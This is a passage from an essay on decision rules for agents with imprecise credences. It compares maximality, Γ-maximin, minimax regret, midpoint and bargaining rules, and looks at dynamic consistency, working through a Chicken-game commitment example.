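Someone who considers each bet separately may decline A because it looks bad at 80%, then decline B because it looks bad at 10%, and so turn down a certain $5. Elga concludes that a rule permitting this must be wrong. An agent that chooses among whole plans won't decline both bets, because accepting both dominates declining both, but it can pick any of the other three plans.

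Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats permissibility like a vague predicate. There are several reasonable places to draw the line between bald and not bald, and a man who is bald by some of these lines but not others is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald. Similarly, an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every distribution in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under only some, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Declining both bets is determinately impermissible because it is impermissible for every value of r.

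Some distributions in Alice's set permit only dd and others permit only ds. So on Rinard's account, it is determinate that one of the two policies is permissible, but indeterminate which. Whichever she commits to, she cannot say that it was clearly permissible. This changes the verdict on her pick, though it doesn't change what she should do, because the account gives her no better option.

Sarah Moss, whose account Lennertz presents and develops, thinks the agent must first identify with one precise credence from its range and then act on it. Alice chooses that credence arbitrarily, and it determines her policy. If she identifies with 0.05, she must follow dd, and if she identifies with 0.12, she must follow ds.

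Moss allows people to identify with different numbers at different times, even without new evidence. In one example, a person can't work out whether their elderly mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. One day they lean towards having her live with them, and refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next day they lean towards the sister, and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have left them one ticket better off, but Moss doesn't think it is irrational to change one's mind like this. She expects people to accept at least one of Elga's bets only because they usually can't change their minds so fast.

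This flexibility is awkward for an agent about to bind itself. Alice might identify with 0.05 on Monday and commit to dd, then identify with 0.12 on Tuesday. By Moss's rule, ds would then be the right policy, but her commitment would still hold her to dd. Moss's account can permit the commitment when Alice makes it, but that leaves open why she should make the same pick later.

Lennertz holds that identifying with a number is accepting a proposition about probabilities, in the sense of "accept" that the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen use. To accept something in this sense is to take it as a premise when deciding what to do, which a person can do without believing it. For example, a householder deciding whether she can afford building work might assume it will cost the top of the quoted range, though she does not believe it will cost that much. On this account, Moss's rule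 needs no special defence, because it follows from a general principle about acting on what one accepts.

That helps with the mismatch between Monday and Tuesday. Alice can accept that p(C) is 0.05 for this commitment only, without adopting it as her opinion. But people usually accept a number in this way for practical reasons. The householder accepts the high figure because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. If Alice has a similar reason, she is no longer merely picking. If she has none, accepting a number seems to add little to picking dd directly, since every value below 0.1 leads to the same policy.

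Lennertz also compares identification with Ruth Chang's view that people facing hard choices can create a reason for one option by an act of will. A reason that Alice creates by committing to dd might explain why she should stick with it, but not why she committed to it.

Seamus Bradley objects to some of the accounts that handle Elga's bets. According to Lennertz, the objection is that these accounts conflict with common choices that Daniel Ellsberg described, and Karge (2021) reports that Bradley considers this defect more severe than the one Elga found. In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds red, blue and yellow marbles, and only the share of red is known. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they like to know the odds. No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires blue to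 be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. An account that requires people to act as some single distribution recommends therefore counts the pattern as a mistake. Alice might similarly favour ds because it is worth −1 whatever p(C) is, but she would then have a reason to choose it over another survivor and would not merely be picking.

### Picking something irrevocable

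Maximality doesn't distinguish between low and high stakes, though people tend to feel that an arbitrary pick is acceptable for soup but not for a commitment that could end in a crash. If all Alice's payoffs were a thousand times larger, dd would be better than ds by 800 at one end of her range and worse by 500 at the other, and both would still be permissible.

Higher stakes make it more worthwhile to look for evidence or arguments before committing, but the search may not help. Suppose Alice thinks harder and narrows her range to between 0.04 and 0.12. The range still includes 0.1, so it still doesn't determine which policy she should choose. Only an argument that moves one end of the range past 0.1 would do that.

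Ullmann-Margalit thought that some large decisions do need separate treatment. In what she calls "opting", a person makes a decision that is likely to transform their beliefs and values and that can't be undone, and they know both of these things. Afterwards, they still measure how their life has gone against the option they rejected. She argues that the usual notion of rational decision is not sufficient for such cases. Opting is so hard to assess because the person who decides and the person who lives with the result may have different standards. Alice's commitment is irrevocable and she knows it, but she doesn't face this difficulty because her values don't change and she goes on judging the commitment from the same prior.

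More depends on the choice of a commitment than on the choice of a single act. Suppose Alice will meet 100 predictors, an unknown share of them crazy, and each foresees what she will do in its own encounter. If she commits to dd throughout, her expected total is −20 if the share is 0.02 and −150 if it is 0.15. If she follows dd in half the encounters and ds in the other half, her expected totals are −60 and −125. Committing to dd gives a wider range of results, but both plans are permissible because they tie for best if the share is 0.1. Irrevocability therefore makes an arbitrary commitment riskier in this sense, but not irrational. Someone who objects to the wider range is appealing to caution, which is a criterion for choosing among permissible policies.

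### Tossing a coin instead

If Alice lets a coin choose between dd and ds, she still has to choose the coin's odds arbitrarily, since every mixture of the two policies is permissible and nothing in her beliefs favours a fair coin. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from a formal lottery of this kind. A lottery has known odds, so Alice can evaluate it as a policy and compare it with others.

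Randomising can also be a mistake when an agent doesn't know which decision it will face. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) apply maximality and E-admissibility to picking strategies, which specify what to pick in every decision that might arise. They find that the rules often forbid randomising among the options that the same rules permit.

The rain bets give a simple illustration, though it is not theirs. Suppose the person will be offered only one bet, with equal chances of its being A or B. Considered alone, either bet is permissible to accept and permissible to decline. At every value of r, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept is worth $1.25 and accepting whichever bet comes is worth $2.50, so accepting dominates tossing the coin. Pettigrew and colleagues show that the result is the same for someone who picks without a coin, if they don't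 know what they will pick and give each permissible option some exact, positive probability.

When the agent has exact probabilities for a sufficiently broad range of possible decisions, maximality permits only strategies that almost surely maximise expected utility under a single distribution. The agent can pick any permissible strategy, but picking separately in each decision may not produce one. For an updateless agent, a strategy is a policy, and comparing policies before picking one already rules out impermissible combinations of choices.

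### Opaque sweetening

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend a further limit on what an agent may pick when there are gaps in value rather than in belief. Suppose a person has no preference between a painting and a holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not create one. A fair coin decided which prize went in the left box and which in the right, and someone then added a dollar to the right box. The person can't see inside the boxes. Philosophers call this case opaque sweetening.

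However the coin landed, the person does not prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left. Statewise Maximality, which unlike maximality compares outcomes state by state, therefore permits taking either box. But the left box offers equal chances of the painting and the holiday. The right box offers the same chances of the same prizes, each made better by an added dollar, so a rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires taking the right box.

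Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance. They use three premises: that preferences are transitive, that only the states in which two gambles differ matter to the preference between them (the Sure-Thing Principle), and that one may reason from chances alone at least when the outcomes are all comparable. The following reconstruction shows how these can be enough. Let P and H be the painting and the holiday, each with its dollar, and imagine three equally likely states. Compare these gambles, which list the prize in each state in order:

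1. (P, H, nothing)
2. (nothing, H, P)
3. (nothing → H, H → nothing, P), that is, (H, nothing, P)
4. (H, P, nothing)

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping a prize with nothing between two equally likely states. Any prize is comparable with nothing, so the person should be indifferent at every step and, by transitivity, between the first gamble and the last. These two gambles have the same outcome in the third state, so the person should also be indifferent between (P, H) and (H, P) when only the first two states are possible. Since (P, H) is better in both states than the same prizes without the dollars, the person should also prefer (H, P) to those prizes without the dollars, which means preferring the right box.

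Alice can face a similar case with her two policies. Suppose one plan is to follow dd on heads and ds on tails, and another is to follow ds on heads and dd on tails, with a bonus of 0.05 either way. Whichever way the coin lands, the policies she would follow under the two plans are incomparable. But if the coin is fair and independent of the predictor's type, the second plan is worth 0.05 more than the first at every value of p(C). The second plan therefore dominates the first, so maximality already forbids picking the first, as Francis and Gustafsson would. It does not forbid picking dd or ds, because neither offers better results than the other with the same chances.

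The agreement depends on the coin having known odds. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, independently of p(C), the second plan would no longer dominate. With heads at 0.6 and p(C) at 0.02, the first plan is worth −0.52 and the second is worth −0.63, even with its bonus. Alice may then pick either plan.

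## Rules for narrowing the choice further

Alice may pick dd or ds without a reason for preferring it, or she can apply a second-stage rule, which is a further criterion for choosing among the permissible policies. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that could serve, most of them as complete decision rules. None of the works discussed below applies its rule to Alice's range of 0.02 to 0.15, so the figures for her case are new calculations. U_p(x) is again the expected utility of policy x under distribution p, and M is the credal set.

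### The worst case

Γ-maximin selects the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest:

choose x to maximise [min over p in M of U_p(x)]

The lowest expected utility of dd in Alice's range is −1.5, at p(C) = 0.15. For ds it is −1, so the rule selects ds.

Troffaes explains Γ-maximin as a game against nature. If an opponent always chose the distribution in M that was worst for the agent, the agent could do no better than to follow this rule. When M contains every possible distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary maximin, which compares worst outcomes. Alice would then compare −10 with −1. But no opponent chooses the distribution she faces. The predictor chooses its move based on her policy, but it doesn't choose whether to be crazy. If she follows Γ-maximin, it has to be because she wants the best guarantee her credal set allows.

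That guarantee can require giving up large potential gains. Since ds is worth −1 under every prior, dd can have a higher worst case only if it beats ds under every prior, and maximality would then have excluded ds already. So Γ-maximin selects ds whenever ds is permissible, however much Alice might gain from dd. In an extreme example from an entrant in the 2026 competition on cluelessness, Γ-maximin selects doing nothing over an act whose expected effect ranges from preventing all of a group's lifelong torture to adding a nanosecond of torture.

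The rule's choice also depends on what else the agent has at stake. Suppose Alice already owns a contract that pays 5 if the predictor is crazy, whatever she does. Then dd is worth −5p(C), which is −0.75 at worst, and ds is worth −1 + 5p(C), which is −0.90 at worst. The rule now selects dd, although the contract adds the same amount to both policies under every prior. This makes some sense, because the contract insures Alice against the type of predictor that makes dd dangerous. But it means she can't apply the rule to the Chicken game without first listing everything else she has at stake that depends on the predictor's type.

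Γ-maximin can also select an option that E-admissibility excludes. Among Troffaes's coin bets, it selects the constant 2.35.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built infra-Bayesianism, a general theory of learning and acting, around worst-case choice. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a gambler with credal sets for uncertainty must learn by trial which of several slot machines to play. In one example, the credal set is a closed interval of probabilities for drawing a red ball, just as Alice's is an interval of values for p(C).

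Vague beliefs are one reason to use a set of probabilities, and the lack of an exactly true hypothesis is another. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees only when one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent that shares the world with others as complex as itself can't expect to have such a hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe the world only partly, and it evaluates each policy by the worst case they allow. It can still average over uncertainty for which it has probabilities. If Alice gave half her confidence to an exact value of 0.04 and half to the full range, dd would be worth −0.95 at worst, and she would choose it.

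Worst-case choice has a well-known problem with new information, which infra-Bayesianism solves. Take the urn of ninety marbles again, with thirty red and the rest now black or yellow. Someone draws one marble. If it is yellow, the agent wins $10. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and must bet on red or black, winning $10 if the bet is right.

| Proportion of black marbles | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
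|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $6.67 |
| 2/3 | $3.33 | $6.67 |

Before the draw, betting on black is the better plan by the worst-case standard. But suppose the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow and updates each distribution in the usual way. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Betting on red is worth at least $3.33 and betting on black may be worth nothing, so the agent abandons its plan.

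*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains such reversals with two games against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set. In the first, the bookie chooses without knowing what the agent will observe, and the agent's best response is the plan it made beforehand. In the second, the bookie knows the observation when choosing, and the best response may differ. The right decision depends on which bookie the agent needs protection from. An updateless agent evaluates policies from the prior, so it treats the bookie as choosing before the observation.

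An infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same result while still updating. In place of each probability distribution it keeps an *affine measure*, which assigns a reward function f the value

λE_μ[f] + b

where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. After an observation, the agent restricts μ to the histories that remain possible and adds to b the expected reward from the histories it has ruled out:

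(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the reward. The agent then rescales the results, which does not change their order. In the urn example, the offset is what the agent would have won from a yellow marble, which is $6.67 if no marbles are black and zero if all sixty are. Adding it back restores the totals in the table, so the agent still bets on black.

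Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment for which it had no reliable probabilities. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. So an agent can choose a policy by its worst case when predictors are involved. The agent was compared with classical agents, so the results don't settle whether Alice should prefer Γ-maximin to the other second-stage rules.

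### Not knowing which decision will come up

An agent can use its decision theory to choose among strategies, including the strategy of following that theory in every decision. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a theory that forbids this strategy cannot be correct.

Γ-maximin fails the test in Pettigrew and colleagues' version of Ellsberg's problem. The urn has the same proportions as before. The agent will face one of two equally likely choices.

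| Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First choice: bet on black, with a bonus of 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second choice: bet on red or yellow, with a bonus of 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Second choice: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first choice, the bet on red is worth 3.33 whatever the proportion of black, while the bet on black could be worth as little as 1. In the second, the bet on black or yellow is always worth 6.67, while the other bet could be worth as little as 4.33. Γ-maximin therefore selects the bet without the bonus in each choice. But a plan to make these two bets has an expected value of 5 whichever marble is drawn, since the agent would win 10 in one choice and nothing in the other. The opposite plan has an expected value of 6 whichever marble is drawn. If the agent applies Γ-maximin to the two plans, it must therefore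 reject the plan that follows Γ-maximin in each choice.

In the May 2025 lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) listed Γ-maximin only as "weakly self-undermining", meaning that it sometimes forbids some of the strategies that follow its recommendations. The September 2025 manuscript shows that it sometimes forbids all of them.

An updateless agent can avoid this problem because its policy already covers both choices, and applying Γ-maximin to whole policies selects the plan worth 6. The result therefore counts against applying the rule to one decision at a time, which an updateless agent doesn't do. The drawback is that if Alice's policy must cover every decision she might face, her choice between dd and ds may depend on decisions that have nothing to do with driving, much as it depended on the contract.

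### Regret

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. Both aim at a choice that works reasonably well whatever turns out to be true. Maximin looks only at how badly an option could turn out, and minimax regret looks at how far it could fall short of the best option available. Applied to a set of priors, the rule is:

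choose x to minimise [max over p in M of (max over y of U_p(y) − U_p(x))]

If p(C) is 0.02, ds falls short of dd by 0.8. If it is 0.15, dd falls short of ds by 0.5. The maximum regret is therefore 0.5 for dd and 0.8 for ds, and the rule selects dd. Alice's contract makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to the value of both policies.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* defines regret differently, over states of the world, which in Alice's case are the predictor's types. ds does worse than dd by 1 against a normal predictor, and dd does worse than ds by 9 against a crazy one. The expected regret under a prior is therefore 9p(C) for dd and 1 − p(C) for ds. The highest values in Alice's range are 1.35 for dd and 0.98 for ds, so this definition selects ds.

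The first version compares dd with the policy Alice would have chosen had she known the right value of p(C), and the second compares it with the policy she would have chosen had she known the predictor's type. The first seems better suited to this stage of the choice, since Alice is trying to resolve her uncertainty about the prior, and she could not have learned the predictor's type from any prior. Still, someone who wants to minimise regret has to decide which comparison to make, and Alice cannot settle that from her evidence.

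If Alice can randomise, the first version no longer selects dd. When she follows dd with probability x, her regret is 0.8(1 − x) at one end of the range and 0.5x at the other. Her maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 8/13 (about 0.62), where it is 0.31.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to options the agent does not take. Suppose Alice cannot randomise, and an insurer offers the contract that pays 5 if the predictor is crazy, at a price of 0.35, but only to drivers who commit to ds.

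| Policy | Regret at p(C) = 0.02 | Regret at p(C) = 0.15 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ds | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| ds with insurance | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The rule now selects ds without insurance. Alice switches from dd to ds because of an offer she turns down, even though the offer gives her no information about the predictor or about what dd and ds would lead to. Defenders can say that the offer shows how much better she could have done if p(C) were high, which is what regret measures.

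### The midpoint and other weights

The midpoint rule evaluates every policy at the middle of the probability range. For Alice that is p(C) = 0.085, where dd has an expected utility of −0.85 and ds has an expected utility of −1, so the rule selects dd. The Hurwicz criterion generalises this rule by taking a weighted average of a policy's lowest and highest expected utilities. Equal weights also select dd, and ds scores higher only if Alice puts more than 8/13 of the weight on the lowest expected utility.

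In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) found that, of six rules for imprecise beliefs, only the midpoint rule always recommended itself. The 2025 handout gives a simpler example. A bettor will be offered a ticket that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. The bettor's probability for the win ranges from a to b. One strategy is to buy whenever the price is below the ticket's value at the midpoint of that range, and another is to toss a fair coin whenever maximality permits both buying and declining. The first strategy has a higher expected value by 1.25(b − a)² pounds whatever the true probability of a win, so it is better under every distribution in the set. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the difference is about 61p.

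However, this mostly supports using a single number consistently. A bettor who used 0.3 throughout would do better than the midpoint rule if the true probability were 0.3, so the midpoint rule does not dominate every other cut-off. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Suppose Alice's range for the probability that a predictor is crazy were 0.04 to 0.18. Its midpoint is 0.11, which favours ds. But she could express the same range as one crazy predictor in 25 to one in 5.6. The midpoint is then about one in 15, or 0.065, which favours dd.

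When a credal set varies in more than one respect, proponents can take the midpoint of each policy's range of expected utilities instead. One of the competition's judges objected that this makes the choice depend on background consequences. Suppose the expected utilities of two acts at the four extreme points of a credal set are (1, −1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, −2). The midpoints are 0 and −1, so the first act ranks higher. Now add a background prospect worth (−1, −1, 1, 1) to both acts. The totals are (0, −2, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 1, −1), with midpoints −1 and 0, so the second act ranks higher. Evaluating both acts under one fixed distribution never leads to such a reversal.

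Other rules give some priors more influence. Elga describes a proposal by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who assign each prior a degree of "epistemic reliability". The agent sets aside the priors that are not reliable enough and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. This doesn't help Alice much. As long as one sufficiently reliable prior puts p(C) above 0.1, the rule selects ds. If none does, maximality applied to the remaining priors would select dd without the worst-case rule.

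She could also average the values in her range, weighting each by its degree of reliability or justification. Equal weights give 0.085 again. To reverse the verdict, she would have to give each value above 0.1 more than 2.56 times the weight of each value below it. So she doesn't need exact weights, only the judgement that high values are not that much better supported than low ones. This judgement is easier to defend than a precise distribution, but DiGiovanni's objection to averaging still applies if her evidence doesn't support it.

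The competition entrant who criticised worst-case choice proposed measuring how strongly the agent's reasons favour one option. When neither option dominates, the measure divides the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For dd against ds this gives 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, where 1 would represent full support for dd and −1 full support for ds. The entrant argued that the border between plausible and implausible distributions is vague, so plausibility probably comes in degrees inside the set too. A commenter replied that if the agent has a set because its evidence is incomplete, the members are just the distributions the evidence fails to rule out, and only conclusions that hold under all of them mean anything. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Alice might find 0.15 barely credible and 0.06 quite natural without being able to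 give either an exact weight. But the formula doesn't capture this difference, because it uses only the ends of the ranges.

### Bargaining among priors

Another approach treats the members of the credal set as parties to a negotiation. Abram Demski sketches a similar idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory), crediting Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Demski splits the prior into hypotheses and imagines them bargaining over the agent's policy until no change would benefit one without harming another. The bargain determines how much weight each hypothesis gets, so even the two sides of a fair coin might not get equal weight. Demski calls the sketch "hand-wavy" and says it is hard to apply to counterfactual mugging, because the branch where the agent pays has nothing to gain from an agreement.

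Alice's problem suits the idea better, because each end of her range favours a different policy. Imagine two delegates, one who thinks p(C) is 0.02 and one who thinks it is 0.15. If they fail to agree, each gets the policy it likes less. The first delegate's fallback is ds, worth −1 by its estimate, and the second's is dd, worth −1.5 by its estimate. Suppose they agree that Alice should follow dd with probability x, and that the predictor foresees the result of the randomising as before. The first delegate gains 0.8x over its fallback and the second gains 0.5(1 − x). Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the agreement with the largest product of gains:

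0.8x × 0.5(1 − x) = 0.4x(1 − x)

The product is largest at x = 1/2, so Alice should toss a fair coin. The first delegate has more at stake, but this doesn't affect the result, because multiplying one side's gains by a constant doesn't move the maximum. If the delegates added their gains instead, the total would be largest at x = 1, and Alice would follow dd. Multiplication protects the delegate with less at stake, since an agreement that gives either delegate nothing has a product of zero. Maximising the product of gains also maximises their geometric mean, which may be why Demski suspects a connection with Garrabrant's "geometric rationality".

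The outcome depends on which delegates take part. With a third delegate who thinks p(C) is 0.085, two of the three favour dd, and the bargain gives dd a probability of 2/3. With delegates spread evenly over the whole range, dd gets a probability of 8/13, the same as under minimax regret.

The result depends even more on the fallback. Without a commitment, Alice gets −1 against either type, just as under ds. If this is what happens when the delegates fail to agree, the second delegate loses from any chance of dd, so it refuses everything except ds. This fallback is arguably more realistic, because it is what would actually happen without an agreement. The fair coin comes from a fallback in which each delegate gets the policy that is worse for it, but no single policy is the worse one for both.

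Demski says that a fixed prior can justify the policy that results from a bargain. For the fair coin, that prior gives the first delegate a weight of 5/13 and the second 8/13, which makes p(C) exactly 0.1. At that value, dd, ds and every mixture of them tie, so the prior permits Alice to toss the coin but gives her no reason to prefer this to following dd.

| Second-stage rule | dd | ds | Selects |
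|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | −1.50 | −1.00 | ds |
| Minimax regret, comparing priors | 0.50 | 0.80 | dd |
| Minimax regret, comparing types | 1.35 | 0.98 | ds |
| Midpoint | −0.85 | −1.00 | dd |
| Nash bargaining, worse policy as fallback | | | Fair coin |
| Nash bargaining, no commitment as fallback | | | ds |

These rules disagree about a choice between two policies with one unknown number, and each has a respectable motive. Alice could use a further principle to choose among the rules, but the candidates (caution, avoiding regret, fairness to each prior) are the motives she started with. A second-stage rule can give her a reason for her policy only if she already has a reason to accept the rule.

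### Choosing on other values

That reason can come from something other than her probabilities. Clifton and DiGiovanni would let an agent apply further principles after maximality, and these can draw on other values, such as moral side constraints. If Alice thinks it wrong to commit herself to crashing into someone, she should choose ds. If she thinks it wrong to reward people who force others off the road, she has a reason to choose dd.

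Such values can decide the choice even when they are weak, because Alice consults them only after comparing expected utilities, so they don't have to outweigh anything. A bonus of 0.05 for dd did not settle her choice because it had to outweigh the 0.5 by which dd might fall short. These values are also specific to the agent, so two agents with the same credal set and the same payoffs might reasonably make different commitments. An agent that cares only about the payoffs in the game has no such values and is left with the rules in the table.

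### The return of precision

Elga raises a general difficulty for what he calls strict rules, such as the midpoint rule. In the case of the stranger's bag, suppose the probability that the next object is toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80%, and a ticket pays $100 if it is. By the midpoint rule, the ticket is worth exactly $45, and a rational person should pay no more than that. Elga argues that if the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 45%, it is just as odd for it to support a price of exactly $45, so the rule defeats the purpose of using unsharp probabilities.

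Γ-maximin is less exposed to this objection. Someone who follows it will pay up to $10 for the ticket and won't sell it for less than $80, so the range still shows in their behaviour. Elga instead classes worst-case rules as too permissive, because they can let an agent turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. But an agent that must commit to one policy can't decline to choose. Γ-maximin gives Alice the single answer ds, which changes at a bonus of exactly 0.5.

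The objection is strongest if the second-stage rule is meant as a requirement of rationality. Alice's evidence and the rule would then determine an exact pattern of choices that the evidence alone seems too thin to support. A defender can reply that Alice adopts the rule to reach a decision, without claiming that her evidence favours dd or that an agent with the same evidence who follows ds is making a mistake. The exactness then comes from her procedure, just as a majority vote can settle a question on which a committee remains divided.

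This reply works, but it makes the rule optional. If Alice adopts the midpoint rule without a reason to prefer it to Γ-maximin, she is still picking, one level up from picking dd. Adopting a rule does have an advantage over picking each time, because a rule applied to many decisions can coordinate them, as in the tennis ticket example. The midpoint rule also ignores more of the credal set than the other rules do. It treats a range of 0.02 to 0.15 the same as a range of 0.08 to 0.09, so once Alice has adopted it, the width of her range no longer affects what she does.

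### Filtering first and ranking second

Finnveden's objection concerns the order of the two stages. In the example of the friend's donation, conditional advice dominates silence, and always recommending the donation is incomparable with both. Suppose the adviser's second criterion ranks silence first, always recommending the donation second and conditional advice last. If conditional advice is unavailable, the adviser stays silent. If it is available, maximality excludes silence, and the adviser recommends the donation because the second criterion ranks that above conditional advice.

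So the adviser switches from silence to recommending because of an option it doesn't take, even though recommending is no better than silence by the first criterion and worse by the second. This switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice between two others. Finnveden thinks a rational agent would not behave this way, and counts the pattern as a reason to doubt the combination of imprecise beliefs and maximality.

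One of the essay's authors replied that they had been thinking of cases where the first criterion permits everything the second permits. In such cases the filter never removes the option that the second criterion ranks highest. The author also asked what the adviser could do that would be less strange. Silence is worse than conditional advice under every prior, while conditional advice ranks last by the second criterion, below a permissible alternative.

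The objection affects only some second-stage rules. If y has higher expected utility than x under every prior in a closed set, then y also has the higher worst case and the higher value at the midpoint. So neither Γ-maximin nor the midpoint rule ranks a dominated policy above the policy that dominates it. Filtering by maximality first therefore doesn't change what these two rules select, and the reversal cannot arise. Minimax regret never selects a dominated policy either, but it violates independence even without the filter, as the insurance example showed.

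Filtering by E-admissibility before applying Γ-maximin can exclude an option with a better worst case than any that remain. One of Troffaes's bets pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and its worst-case expected payoff is 2.28. In a choice between this bet and a constant payoff of 2.35, both are E-admissible and Γ-maximin selects the constant. When his other bets are also available, E-admissibility excludes the constant, and Γ-maximin selects the first bet. An agent that wants to choose by worst case therefore has a reason to filter by maximality instead.

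The remaining criteria, those based on other values, can favour a dominated policy because they don't depend on expected utility. If the value is an absolute constraint, the agent can avoid this problem by applying it before eliminating dominated policies, rather than after. Suppose Alice thinks it wrong, whatever the expected utility, to let a coin decide whether she will risk someone's life. Tossing a coin between dd and ds dominates h, her option with the bumpers. Once she rules out the coin, none of her remaining options dominates h, so she can still choose it. This solution doesn't work for values that only rank the options without forbidding any. If Alice merely prefers not to toss coins, she has to decide whether that preference matters enough to accept a policy that is worse under every prior.

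## Keeping to one policy over time and across copies

Alice has to follow her policy at every decision, whether she picked it freely or used a second-stage rule. An agent with a single prior has little need to remember which policy it chose. In a later version of Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent receives an input, compares every mapping from inputs to outputs without using that input, and then does what the best mapping prescribes for it. The agent can repeat this calculation at every decision. As long as a single policy is best, it gets the same answer each time, so its acts all follow the same policy.

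An agent with several permissible policies has no such guarantee. It may follow one policy on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Each act then belongs to a permissible policy, but there may be no permissible policy that contains both.

### How two permissible picks can combine badly

Elga's two bets, A against rain and B on rain, are a simple case. The agent's credence in H, the hypothesis that it will rain, again ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Maximality and E-admissibility permit accepting only A, only B or both. They don't permit refusing both, because that leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains.

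Comparing whole plans protects the agent from refusing both bets only if it keeps to the plan it picks. If it compares the plans when Bet A comes up, then compares them again and makes a new choice when Bet B comes up, it could still refuse both.

| Pick at Bet A | Pick at Bet B: "A only" | Pick at Bet B: "B only" | Pick at Bet B: "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A only" | Accepts A | Accepts both | Accepts both |
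| "B only" | Refuses both | Accepts B | Accepts B |
| "Both" | Accepts A | Accepts both | Accepts both |

The agent refuses both bets if it picks "B only" first and "A only" second. It would find no error in either calculation if it checked them.

If the agent picks at random with equal chances, this happens one time in nine. Picking afresh does not lower its average payoff in this case. It accepts each bet two times in three, which is worth $3.33 on average whatever the probability of H, and it would average the same by picking one plan at random and keeping to it. The problem is that picking afresh can leave the agent with a plan it had already rejected under every distribution in its credal set.

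A reader of *Winning isn't enough* raised a similar problem with DiGiovanni, one of its authors. The reader described an agent that, at each step, finds all the undominated plans, picks one by some criterion, and takes that plan's next action. DiGiovanni agreed that this procedure would probably be dynamically inconsistent. To avoid that, the agent must also exclude any plan it would have excluded from its earlier perspective. DiGiovanni added that this matters only to someone who cares about norms of rationality that apply across time.

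### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists distinguish several ways of making a series of choices. A naive agent chooses the plan that now looks best among those still open to it, takes the next step, and then reconsiders. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and considers only plans it would carry out. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even at points where it would otherwise choose differently.

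In the Chicken game, suppose p(C) is exactly 0.02, so that dd is the best policy, and Alice updates on the predictor's move. If she is naive, she intends to follow dd but would swerve if the predictor dared. If she is sophisticated, she knows this and does not plan to follow dd. Either way she gets −1, and only a resolute Alice would go through with dd. Sami Petersen observes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that people working on AI alignment often discuss resolute choice informally under the name "updatelessness".

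Petersen's post defends agents with gaps in their preferences against the charge that they play dominated strategies. It proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), which permits a plan if and only if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans available now, and
- (b) the agent did not earlier strictly prefer another such plan to it.

Strong maximality comes from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). This rule excludes any option that the agent ranks below another, then any option that the agent rates equal to an excluded one, and so on. The exclusions after the first step matter only if the agent's preferences are intransitive. A policy that is exactly as good as a dominated policy under every prior is itself dominated, so strong maximality and maximality permit the same policies for Alice.

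Petersen describes clause (b) as a partial tie-breaking rule. In Elga's case, it has to cover plans that are no longer available. Once the agent has refused Bet A, it can only accept or refuse Bet B, and neither of those plans dominated the other at the start. Accepting both bets did dominate refusing both, but that plan is no longer available. If clause (b) covers it anyway, the agent has to accept B.

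DSM doesn't require the agent to stick to the plan it first picked. An agent that accepts Bet A intending to accept both bets can still refuse B, because "A only" is also permissible. The agent needs to remember what it did and how it ranked the plans at the start, but not which plan it picked.

### What Petersen proves

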